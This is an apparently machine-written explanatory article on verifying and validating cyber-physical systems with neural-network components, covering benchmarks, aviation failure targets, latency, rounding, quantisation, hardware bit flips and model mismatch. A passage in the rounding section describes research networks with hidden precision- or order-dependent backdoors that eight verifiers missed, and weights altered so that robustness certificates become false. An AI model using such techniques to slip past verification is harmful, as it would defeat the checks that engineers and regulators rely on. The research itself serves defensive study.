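# Verifying and validating cyber-physical systems that contain learned components

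## What is a cyber-physical system with a learned component, and what does verifying it mean?

A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and act on the physical world. Examples include cars with cruise control, airliners, surgical robots and power grids. Programmers have traditionally written the software for these systems by hand, following a document that sets out what it must do. Over the past decade or so, engineers have also begun to build in learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. These are usually neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with hundreds to billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers step by step until the formula's outputs roughly match a set of examples.

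Engineers use learned components mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. For example, no one has a workable definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, but a network can learn from labelled photographs to pick out most pedestrians. Without written rules, it is harder to show that the system is safe, because the usual method starts from them.

### The closed loop

Most of these systems share one layout. Sensors such as cameras and radar take measurements. Perception software turns the measurements into a description of the surroundings, for example, a car 80 m ahead moving at 32 m/s. Planning software picks a course of action, control software converts it into commands, and actuators (brakes, motors, rudders) carry out the commands on the plant. Engineers use "plant" to mean the physical thing under control, together with the equations that describe its motion.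 After the plant moves, the sensors take new measurements and the cycle repeats, which is why the system is called a closed loop.

Because of the feedback loop, a component's outputs affect its later inputs. When a network labels photographs, an error on one doesn't affect the next. But if a controller brakes a little late, the car is closer to the one ahead at the next reading. The controller may have seen few such situations in training, so it may well err again.

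Learned components can appear almost anywhere in the loop. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a typical architecture for a self-driving car. Its perception stage has eight vision components for different sensors and tasks. Their outputs go to modules that merge the readings and locate the car on a map, and these modules may be learned too. Planning and control can use classical methods, learning, or both. The newest learned components are foundation models, which are very large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes their growing use in vehicles, drones and robots, and warns that information can be lost at every boundary between stages. For example, if a perception network assigns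 a 60% probability to a pedestrian but passes on only the word "pedestrian", the planner can't recover that uncertainty.

### A cruise control small enough to write down

A self-driving car is too big to reason about on paper. A much smaller system, useful as a running example, comes from an annual friendly competition among research tools that analyse neural networks in closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set out its 12 benchmark problems, the first of which is an adaptive cruise control. One car follows another along a straight road. The following car, which the report calls the ego car, tries to hold a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) while keeping a safe distance. Each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, and obeys

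$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

Here $a_c$ is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and the last term models air drag. The third equation adds a lag, so the actual acceleration takes about half a second to get most of the way to a newly commanded value.

The learned component is the controller, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. It has fewer than 2,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions or billions in a vision network. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and its output is the commanded acceleration. The computer runs the network every 0.1 s and holds the command constant in between (sample-and-hold), so at 30 m/s the car travels 3 m between decisions. The benchmark has no camera, and the network receives the true distance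 and speeds, so there are no perception errors.

At the start the lead car is somewhere between 90 and 110 m along the road, doing 32 to 32.2 m/s. The ego car is at 10 to 11 m, doing 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither is accelerating. The gap is therefore between 79 and 100 m. Then the lead car brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s the gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's own speed:

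$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}.$$

At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 m. This rule is not demanding. By hand calculation, an ego car that held its speed from the least favourable start would still have a gap of about 67 m after 5 s, so the network would have to speed the car up to break the rule. The problem is interesting because the rule must hold for every combination of starting values, and there are infinitely many. The competition tests whether a tool can prove the rule for all of them at once.

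### Verification, validation and the level of the claim

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and models fit the system's real use and the real world. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements and validation to the "intended purpose in the intended environment".

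For the cruise control, verification means checking whether the inequality holds for 5 s from every permitted start. Validation means checking whether that result matters for a real car. The lead car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², whereas a driver in an emergency can brake several times harder. After 5 s it is still travelling at about 23 m/s, so the scenario ends long before either car stops. The scenario also has no hills, rain or third car cutting in. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as checking for a collision, but the inequality is stricter in one way, since a car can violate it without colliding. None of this is a flaw in the benchmark, which exists to compare tools. But proving the inequality would complete only the verification, and almost all the work of validating a real car would remain.

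In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article for an online handbook of systems engineering, Pullum holds that these definitions stay the same when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the learned part as one more subsystem, and check it and its interfaces like any other. That seems right as a matter of definition, but engineers must still decide which claims about the subsystem are worth checking.

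A component property concerns one part alone. For example, the cruise control network might be required to command zero or negative acceleration whenever the gap is below the safe distance. One can check this against the network's formula without a model of the car. The gap rule is a system property because it concerns the positions of two cars over five seconds. Whether it holds depends on the combined effect of the network, the sluggish response, the 0.1 s hold and the lead car's braking.

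Neither property implies the other. The car could break the gap rule even if the network satisfied the component property at every possible input. If the car is accelerating when it reaches the limit, the new command takes effect too slowly to keep it from crossing. Conversely, a network might give an absurd command at a gap of 2 m, but the system could still be safe if the loop never brings the car that close. Researchers have split their competitions along this line. Sasaki and colleagues cover the contest for closed loops, and a sister contest, VNN-COMP, covers networks in isolation.

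Component-level results are harder to relate to system-level safety when the component processes camera images. As Zheng and colleagues note, safety requirements concern objects, distances and how they change over time, while a vision network's inputs are pixels. High accuracy on an image benchmark does not establish that the car containing the network stays within its limits or fails safely.

### Safety engineering with written requirements

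Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they try to reduce it below a level that society tolerates, not to zero. The National Academies describe the standard procedure, which starts from hazards rather than from the design. For cruise control, one hazard is that the car fails to slow when traffic ahead slows, and another is that it brakes hard for no reason. Engineers estimate how likely and how serious each hazard would be, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements for the whole system. Then they divide those into requirements for the hardware and for each piece of software.

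They often draw the process as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through design to the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of units, subsystems and finally the whole system, with each level checked against the requirements at the same height. Tracing links the requirements, code and tests. An inspector should be able to pick a requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that exercises it, or pick a piece of code and find the requirement it is there to meet.

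A part's assurance level, which depends on how severe its failure would be, determines how much of this work it needs. One common scale for industrial systems runs from safety integrity level 1, which might suit a traffic light, to level 4, which might suit an aircraft's electronic flight controls. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

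Civil aviation has its own scale, and its different treatment of hardware and software matters a good deal for learned components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation sets numerical failure targets for hardware but deliberately sets none for software. Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so a failure rate makes sense. A programming error is present from the start and gives the same wrong answer whenever the same input comes up. For software, the rules therefore use the assurance level to set how rigorously developers must look for errors.

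The approach as a whole has an excellent record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person could fly daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### When the training set is the specification

The National Academies write that the specification for a learned component is "a set of training examples". This does not change the top of the V. The cruise control's gap rule and list of hazards are the same whether the controller is a network or a page of code, but the method stops working further down the V.

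The first thing lost with a neural network is the ability to trace a requirement to the part of the controller that implements it. In a hand-written controller, an inspector could find the line that multiplies the speed by the 1.4 s time gap. The network has nearly 2,000 numbers, each of which contributes a little to every command, and none of them is the time gap. An inspector could not learn which requirement they serve by reading them one by one.

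Training examples also make a less complete specification than a written rule. A rule such as "brake if the gap is below the limit" applies to cases its author never pictured, but a set of examples specifies only the responses it contains. Nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so the National Academies call such a specification always incomplete. They say that safety has to rest on a kind of smoothness, meaning that the right response to an input between two training examples should lie between the responses to those two. For the cruise control, which has five inputs, an engineer can at least plot the examples and look for holes. But "between" means little for images, because pictures are far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

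A component can also learn a wrong rule that fits its training examples. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. This would have happened even if every label had been correct, because snow and bears appeared together in the training data. A test set from the same source would have the same pattern, so the system would pass.

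The examples may themselves contain mistakes. People label training images by drawing a box around each object and naming it, and they miss some objects and mislabel others. Other tasks have no single right answer. At a gap of 83 m, for example, many accelerations would do, and whether one of them was a good choice depends on what happens over the next few seconds. In a survey that Pullum cites, engineers who work with machine learning listed the lack of an oracle, a way to tell whether a given output is correct, among their top difficulties.

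Finally, ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. An algorithm can lower that average by doing slightly better on common cases and much worse on rare ones, and many of the dangerous cases in traffic are rare.

The National Academies propose that engineers still write specifications, but for the data. Designers would first divide the operational design domain (the stated roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work) into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario, they would set an accuracy target based on the harm an error could do, and state how much data the component needs and how that data must vary. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. This restores some of what tracing provided, because engineers can trace a hazard to a scenario and then to a body of data, but the specification remains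 incomplete. The scheme includes a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, and the committee concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether the novel inputs used to test the detector resemble the ones it will encounter.

### 97% and one in a billion

The committee's central finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers "have different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled". In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports how two members described this difference. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can achieve the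 safety they want, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

The best vision algorithm that the National Academies cite, from a 2019 paper, correctly classifies 97.0% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They give an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own, and that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though the learned parts cannot.

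The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers are in different units. The 3% is errors per image. The one in a billion, at least in aviation, is failures per hour of operation, and it applies to a single failure condition, meaning one particular way for the aircraft to get into danger. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together, and a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also relates the severity of a failure condition to its average probability per flight hour. For a minor failure condition, according to Pai, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour, a million times higher than the limit for a potentially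 fatal one.

So the size of the gap depends on the system around the component. If a camera delivers 30 images a second and a network gets 3% of them wrong, the network makes more than 3,000 errors an hour, and the gap looks far larger than the committee's comparison suggests. But most single-image errors do no harm, because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later, so the gap looks far smaller if only harmful errors count.

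Even the 3% does not belong to the network alone. A network that has finished training is deterministic: the same image always gets the same answer. Pai therefore defines its probability of failure through the inputs,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf 1_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $\mathbf 1_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gets input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ turns up in use. Move the same network from a sunny city to a foggy one and its failure rate changes, though not one number inside it has.

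Pai works through the conversion for one case, a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are looking out for signs anyway, so a missing warning counts as minor. After dividing up the allowance among the parts of the system, Pai arrives at a target for the learned component of at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system looks at 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It misses the sign, then, if the network fails on 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss on one image, and the images are independent,

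$$\Pr(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This meets the target as long as $p$ is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which allows the network to be wrong on one image in ten. On these assumptions, the system would then miss about one sign in 20,000. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

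The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors on different images are independent. Successive video images of the same sign are nearly identical, so if low sun or dirt causes an error in one, it will probably cause an error in the next. In the extreme case, where the network is either right on all 12 images or wrong on all 12, a system whose network exactly meets its per-image requirement misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai grants that the images are not independent, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements and that verification has to use realistic, correlated sequences. That reply is fair only if engineers also test the 2-in-10,000 target itself on whole approaches to a sign, because a score on separate images cannot show whether the system meets it.

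## How do timing, rounding and hardware faults change what a learned component does?

Pai's taxiway calculation treats a trained network as a fixed function. The network's formula is fixed, but the computer that evaluates it takes time, rounds most intermediate results and occasionally has a faulty circuit. The plant can therefore behave differently even though nobody has retrained the network.

### From exposure to actuator

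By the time a brake responds to a camera image, the image is old. The sensor collects light for a short time (the exposure) and then reads out the pixels. The camera compresses the image and sends it to a computer, which unpacks it and holds it in a queue until the neural network is ready. After the network has run, the command travels to the actuator's controller, and the motor or brake takes a little longer to respond. Engineers call the total delay the end-to-end latency, and they call its variation between frames jitter.

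Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, timed most of this path on a miniature car that a neural network steered around a printed track. The network ran on a desktop computer, which exchanged images and commands with the car over Wi-Fi. They synchronised the clocks of the camera, the computer and the car to within about 2 ms and followed 528 frames from camera to motor.

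| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Unpacking the image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting in the queue | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Running the network | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Car's controller to motor | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

The network accounts for 2.5 ms of a 59.5 ms median. Images waited in the queue five times as long as that, and Wi-Fi delays on the return trip produced the worst cases. (The medians do not add up to the total because each row is a separate statistic.)

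This table omits some of the delay because the clock starts when the camera timestamps the frame, after the exposure. When Couto and his co-workers pointed the camera at a millisecond clock on a screen, the first stage took 65 ms rather than 27 ms. The screen causes some of the extra time, so the table omits at most 37 ms. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), which concerns robots driven by vision-language-action models, reports similar hidden delays: a 17.7 ms error in the camera's timestamp, 32.8 ms to read out the image, and about 15 ms between a command and the resulting motion.

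Delays on full-size vehicles can be much longer. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a car running Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package. Passing messages between programs on the same computer, which involves packing, copying and unpacking the sensor data, took 369 ms of that. Shared memory cut the total to 290 ms. They calculate that this would shorten an emergency stop from 40 mph by 4.14 m, the distance the car covers in the time saved. Mechanical parts and networks add further delay. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured about 500 ms for the full loop over a mobile network in a remotely driven research car. Up to 60% of that was the lag between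 the remote driver turning a steering wheel and the car's own wheel following.

The speed of the network alone is a poor guide to the speed of the loop. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on a real vehicle of six foundation models for driving, with a deadline of 1.2 s. The median inference time of one model, DriveVA, met the deadline, but its median time from exposure to finished plan was 1.50 s, and it missed the deadline every time. A model can be rejected if its inference time alone exceeds the deadline, but one that is fast enough on that measure still has to be timed over the whole loop.

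### What a delay costs

At 30 m/s, a car with a 100 ms delay acts on a position that is 3 m out of date, so a parked lorry is 3 m closer than the software estimates. The error is smaller in the cruise control benchmark because both cars are moving. Near the end of the scenario the lead car is travelling at about 23 m/s, so even if the ego car is still travelling at 30 m/s, a 100 ms delay makes the measured gap only 0.7 m too large.

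*SWIFT* (2026) tested larger delays in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reports a driving score of 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with 1,000 ms. At the longest delay, the software completed fewer than 1% of 660 route runs successfully. The experiment does not isolate the effect of delay, because the software made each decision only after the previous one had taken effect. At 1,000 ms, it was therefore also steering only once a second.

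The miniature car tolerated delay far better. Couto and colleagues added delays of up to 300 ms in a simulated copy of the car, and it never left its route, although its average error on the most sensitive route grew from 2.5 cm to 11 or 12 cm. The real car drives itself at 0.15 m/s, so it covers 4.5 cm in 300 ms, while a car on a motorway covers 9 m. Tolerance to delay depends on the whole control loop, including the car's speed, so it can't be determined from the network alone.

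### Why the worst case is hard to bound

A proof about the loop needs an upper limit on the delay rather than an average. The classical measure is the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on a given processor with any permitted input. Once engineers have that figure for every task, they can check that they will all meet their deadlines.

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) explains why it is hard to guarantee a useful upper bound on the running time of self-driving software. Some of the work grows with features of the scene, such as the number of objects or the density of a laser scan. The rest of the variation comes from the hardware. Fast processors keep recently used data in small local memories (caches) and guess what to compute next, and several programs compete for the same memory. A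 guaranteed bound that allows for all of this is too long to be useful. The usual alternative is to take the longest time seen in testing and add a margin, but the true worst case may be longer still. GPUs, the chips that run most networks, make running time even harder to bound because, as *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) notes, their internal scheduling is largely a black box.

Competition for a shared chip can greatly slow a network. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports run times for one network on a small computer's CPU. The average was 14.5 ms with nothing else running. Under a realistic mixture of other work it rose to 104 ms, and one run in a hundred took longer than 165 ms. The network's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would have missed the slowdown. On the same device's GPU, the network stayed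 below 11 ms under the same load.

Moving the network to a GPU helps but does not remove the problem. On many embedded devices, the GPU and the general-purpose processor share one main memory. *Ripple* (2026) reports that on one such chip, the general-purpose processor could read about 150 GB/s until the GPU's data overflowed its cache, and only 85 GB/s afterwards. If two networks share a GPU, how much one slows down depends on what the other is, even when each has a fixed share of the processing units, according to *PairSight* (2026). Reserving a processor core to start the GPU's work doesn't fully protect that work from delays either. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that unrelated programs still caused delays through the operating system and memory, and that these delays disappeared only when the GPU ran its loop without waiting for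 the general-purpose processor.

Some variation has no visible cause in the software. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) describes an embedded GPU on which operations slowed in bursts of up to three. Heat and clock throttling were not responsible. A sister model of the chip ran identical code without the bursts, so timing evidence from one chip model may not hold for another.

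*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that, in a simulated version of Autoware, changing only the order in which the computer ran its tasks cut the longest observed delay by 63%, to under 25 ms. Delays could still be longer, since an observed maximum is weaker than a bound. Yano and Azumi conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. They want timing analysis to give the probability of exceeding each limit, and an emergency stop that is certain to run when a deadline is missed.

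### A controller that passes with a hold and fails without one

The interval between commands matters as well as the delay. The clearest example is the single pendulum, which, like the cruise control, is a benchmark from the ARCH-COMP26 competition. A ball sits on a lightweight beam above a motorised pivot. At the start, the beam leans between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) from upright and may be moving slowly. A network sets the motor's torque every 0.05 s and holds it constant in between. From 0.5 s to 1 s after the start, the lean must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

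Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved this for every permitted start. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a controller that updates its command continuously, and the same network fails when it runs that way. A simulation that starts with the largest lean and speed is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s.

This is surprising because engineers usually think of continuous feedback as the ideal that sampling approximates. A likely explanation is that a held command is always slightly out of date. As the beam swings towards upright, a continuous controller reduces its push at once, while the sampled one keeps up its earlier, stronger push for up to 0.05 s. The extra push may be just enough to meet a requirement with a deadline. The verdicts do not contradict each other, because they concern two different systems. The cruise control passes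 under both readings. Sasaki and colleagues name Attitude Control as a second benchmark where the reading matters, but their table and text give different results for immrax on it.

More often, holding a command for a long time does harm. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a driving network whose performance in simulation collapsed when its camera processing slowed to five updates a second and each command stayed fixed between updates. When a fast extra stage refreshed the command between updates, the same slowdown barely changed the driving score.

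The pendulum proofs also assume that the period is exactly 0.05 s. The miniature car nominally recorded ten frames a second, but the actual rate was between 7.5 and 7.9, with occasional gaps of up to 1.04 s. A proof covering such hardware would have to allow for a range of periods and delays, and that range would have to come from the timing analysis that Yano and Azumi describe as unfinished.

### Why the order of addition matters

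Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ has no effect. In this format, therefore,

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

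The 64-bit format has more digits and gives 1 both times.

Each neuron in a network adds up a long list of products. A GPU splits the list into pieces, sums the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images in the batch, and on some systems it varies from run to run. Because rounding makes the sum depend on that order, the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image on two machines.

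Rounding usually changes a component's output very little. The cruise control's network outputs an acceleration, and an error in the seventh digit is negligible compared with the margin of about 15 m on the gap rule. Rounding matters more when a component uses numbers to make a choice. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so when two scores are almost equal, a rounding error in the last digit can change the result from "pedestrian" to "shadow".

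Compression changes the numbers far more. The computer in a car or aircraft is smaller than the machines used to train the network, so developers often convert the network to 8-bit whole numbers, a step called quantisation. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical accelerator chip calculates with these numbers. Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the inputs to each layer run from −128 to 127. The chip multiplies them and adds up the products in a 32-bit register. It then divides the sum by a power of two, rounds it and clips any result that doesn't fit in 8 bits.

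Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order unless a sum overflows, so quantisation removes one source of disagreement between machines, but it leaves each number with only 256 possible values. If the cruise control's distance input covered 0 to 110 m, one step would be about 43 cm. The quantised network is a different function from the one its developers trained, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call this problem "deployment divergence" in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Europe's aviation regulator expects an analysis of the consequences whenever the platform that runs the network changes.

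### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most tools for verifying neural networks prove properties of a network's mathematical formula, evaluated without rounding. The better ones account for rounding in their own calculations, so their proofs are correct for the formula, but the deployed network also rounds and its output may fall outside the proved range. The standard files for exchanging networks do not help, because they leave out most details of the final implementation, including number formats and numerical shortcuts (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025).

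Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this gap. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. One result of this sum leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, and the other scrambles them. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions were sensitive to the order of addition. One scored 98.11% on a GPU that processed ten images at a time, and 0.11% on the same GPU with the same library when it processed them one at a time.

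They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks, some in several configurations. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of those that depend on order. Missing the precision backdoor is a practical problem because an ordinary change of number format triggers it. The order backdoor they missed is so far only a theoretical problem, since it never triggered in any of the environments they tried.

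Nobody builds such a network by accident, so the more practical worry is whether rounding undermines proofs about honestly trained ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a program that certifies image classifiers. The program checks that no change to an image smaller than a distance $\varepsilon$ can alter its label. For each rival class, it takes the margin $m$ by which the winning score leads, and a constant $L$ that limits how fast the margin can shrink as the image changes. It issues a certificate if

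$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

for every rival. The certifier works in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, and $L$ is deliberately cautious. One might expect that caution to absorb any rounding in the network.

Rounding can make a robustness certificate false. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found certified images whose label changed within the certified distance, but only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The smallest possible change to one pixel, a single step in brightness, is about $4 \times 10^{-3}$. A search over real test images found no false certificates at the distances used in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the failures appeared at distances from $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$, about the size of a brightness step, so lower precision reduces the safety margin.

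Murray then altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard distance. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. For the two other networks, the counts were 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

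For a network built in good faith and run in 32-bit arithmetic, the danger seems small, but the certificate doesn't establish this. A buyer who gets both the network and its certificate from a supplier has more reason to worry. To address the problem, Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any image within distance $\varepsilon$, and requires a margin large enough to cover that movement as well. The new check takes milliseconds per image and has little downside on four of the five image classifiers. It assumes a standard form of rounding and so far covers only fairly simple networks. Szász and colleagues likewise expect any sound method to need strong assumptions about the machine.

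### Judging a counterexample to four decimal places

Rounding also causes difficulty in VNN-COMP, the competition for tools that analyse networks in isolation. When a tool reports that a network violates a requirement, it must supply a counterexample, an input that causes the violation. The organisers check this by running the network on that input, but their computer may round differently from the tool, so the check may not reproduce a genuine violation.

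In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints. This changed the problem, because a slightly enlarged set of inputs may contain a violation when the stated set contains none. One tool could prove the requirement while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the new rule, under which a counterexample's input must meet its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any other tool's claim of proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample goes into a separate class that earns full points but cannot count against another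 tool.

The organisers call this a compromise. Fixing the software makes the results repeatable, but they concede that it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. That is acceptable in a contest, which only needs a standard everyone agrees on. In a car or an aircraft, what matters is the result computed by the chip and software on board, which is a good reason to repeat borderline checks there.

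### Bit flips and silent data corruption

Rounding errors occur all the time but have a known maximum size, whereas hardware faults are rare but can cause enormous errors. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and a worn or badly made circuit can produce the same wrong bit repeatedly. The size of the error depends heavily on which bit is wrong. In the 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent changes the value to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

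Many hardware faults do no harm. Others crash the program or set off an error detector, which gives the system a chance to react. The worst outcome is silent data corruption, in which the result is wrong but the hardware reports no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 language model on up to 16,000 GPUs, where silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions.

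Because such faults are rare, researchers create them on purpose, usually in simulation. Jonckers and co-workers flipped single bits in a simulated 8-bit accelerator while it classified images, and compared each answer with the fault-free one. The classification was most sensitive to flips in the 32-bit register that holds the running sum of products. These flips changed the answer in up to about 25% of cases for a simple digit classifier, 2.5% for a better-designed one and 30% for a network that classified small colour photographs. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely mattered, because they can cause only a limited error, which the rounding and clipping that follow often erase.

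Jonckers and colleagues attribute the 30% to that network's lower accuracy (70.8%, against 98.6% for the better digit classifier), since a smaller disturbance can change a low-confidence prediction. The explanation is plausible, but the two networks also did different tasks, so the comparison can't confirm it. Bit flips in stored weights can be worse. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which a single flip in the top bits of the weights made a network's output nearly random.

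Researchers cannot test a flip in every bit of a large network with every input, so they test a sample. *TreeFI* (2026) describes how to choose the sample by grouping values that respond similarly to a flip. Like most such studies, it assumes that each fault flips one bit. Tung and his co-workers give a reason to doubt that testing single-bit flips is enough. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, using more than three million hours of computing time, and fixed one gate's signal permanently at 0 or 1 in each trial. Of about 600 million corrupted values, half had turned into zeros. Most of the rest had flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of those had just one flipped bit. Permanent defects may behave differently from the brief flips that *TreeFI* concerns, so the result does not refute the single-bit assumption for faults caused by radiation.

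Software often checks for infinities and for "not a number", a code for undefined results, because doing so takes little computation. In the same experiment, only 1.01% of the corrupted values were of this kind, which suggests that the check would miss most corruption. It might catch somewhat more than 1% of faults, though, because a single fault often corrupted thousands of values and the check needs to find only one. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results is more thorough but, as Tung and colleagues note, doubles the computation.

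The 25% and 30% are the chances of a wrong answer once a bit has flipped in a particular register. None of these percentages is the failure rate a safety engineer needs. To compare them with aviation's limits per flight hour, an engineer would have to multiply them by how often such flips occur, which depends on the chip, its shielding and the altitude. The engineer would also have to trace the error's effect through the control loop. If a brief fault made the cruise control command an acceleration of 3 m/s² for one 0.1 s period, the car would gain only 0.3 m/s, but a flipped bit in a stored weight could distort every command until the network was reloaded.

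## Why is the physical side so hard to model?

Engineers need a model of the car both to trace how a flipped bit affects its behavior on the road and to prove that it keeps a safe gap. The cruise control benchmark's equations assume a flat road and brakes that deliver any deceleration the controller commands. A real car departs from these equations in many ways, and engineers call the difference model mismatch. A proof about the equations applies to the real car only to the extent that they describe it accurately.

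### What a standard model leaves out

Friction is hard to model because it changes abruptly when an object starts to move. A 10 kg box on a floor might need a push of 49 N to start moving but only 39 N to keep moving. At 48 N it stays still, and at 50 N it accelerates at about 1 m/s². A small error in the friction value can therefore change whether the box moves at all, as well as how fast. This problem arises constantly with robot hands. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes real contacts that alternate between sticking, slipping and separating while the materials deform. To run fast, simulators usually treat a contact as a single point or as a small spring and damper, which can produce forces that do not exist in reality and grips that slip when they should hold.

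Tyres have a similar limit. As a driver brakes harder, the tyre slips slightly against the road and the braking force rises to a peak. Beyond that peak, the wheel starts to lock and the force falls. The limit is a deceleration of roughly 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and about 1 m/s² on ice. The benchmark does not model tyres, so a command of −3 m/s² works equally well on any surface.

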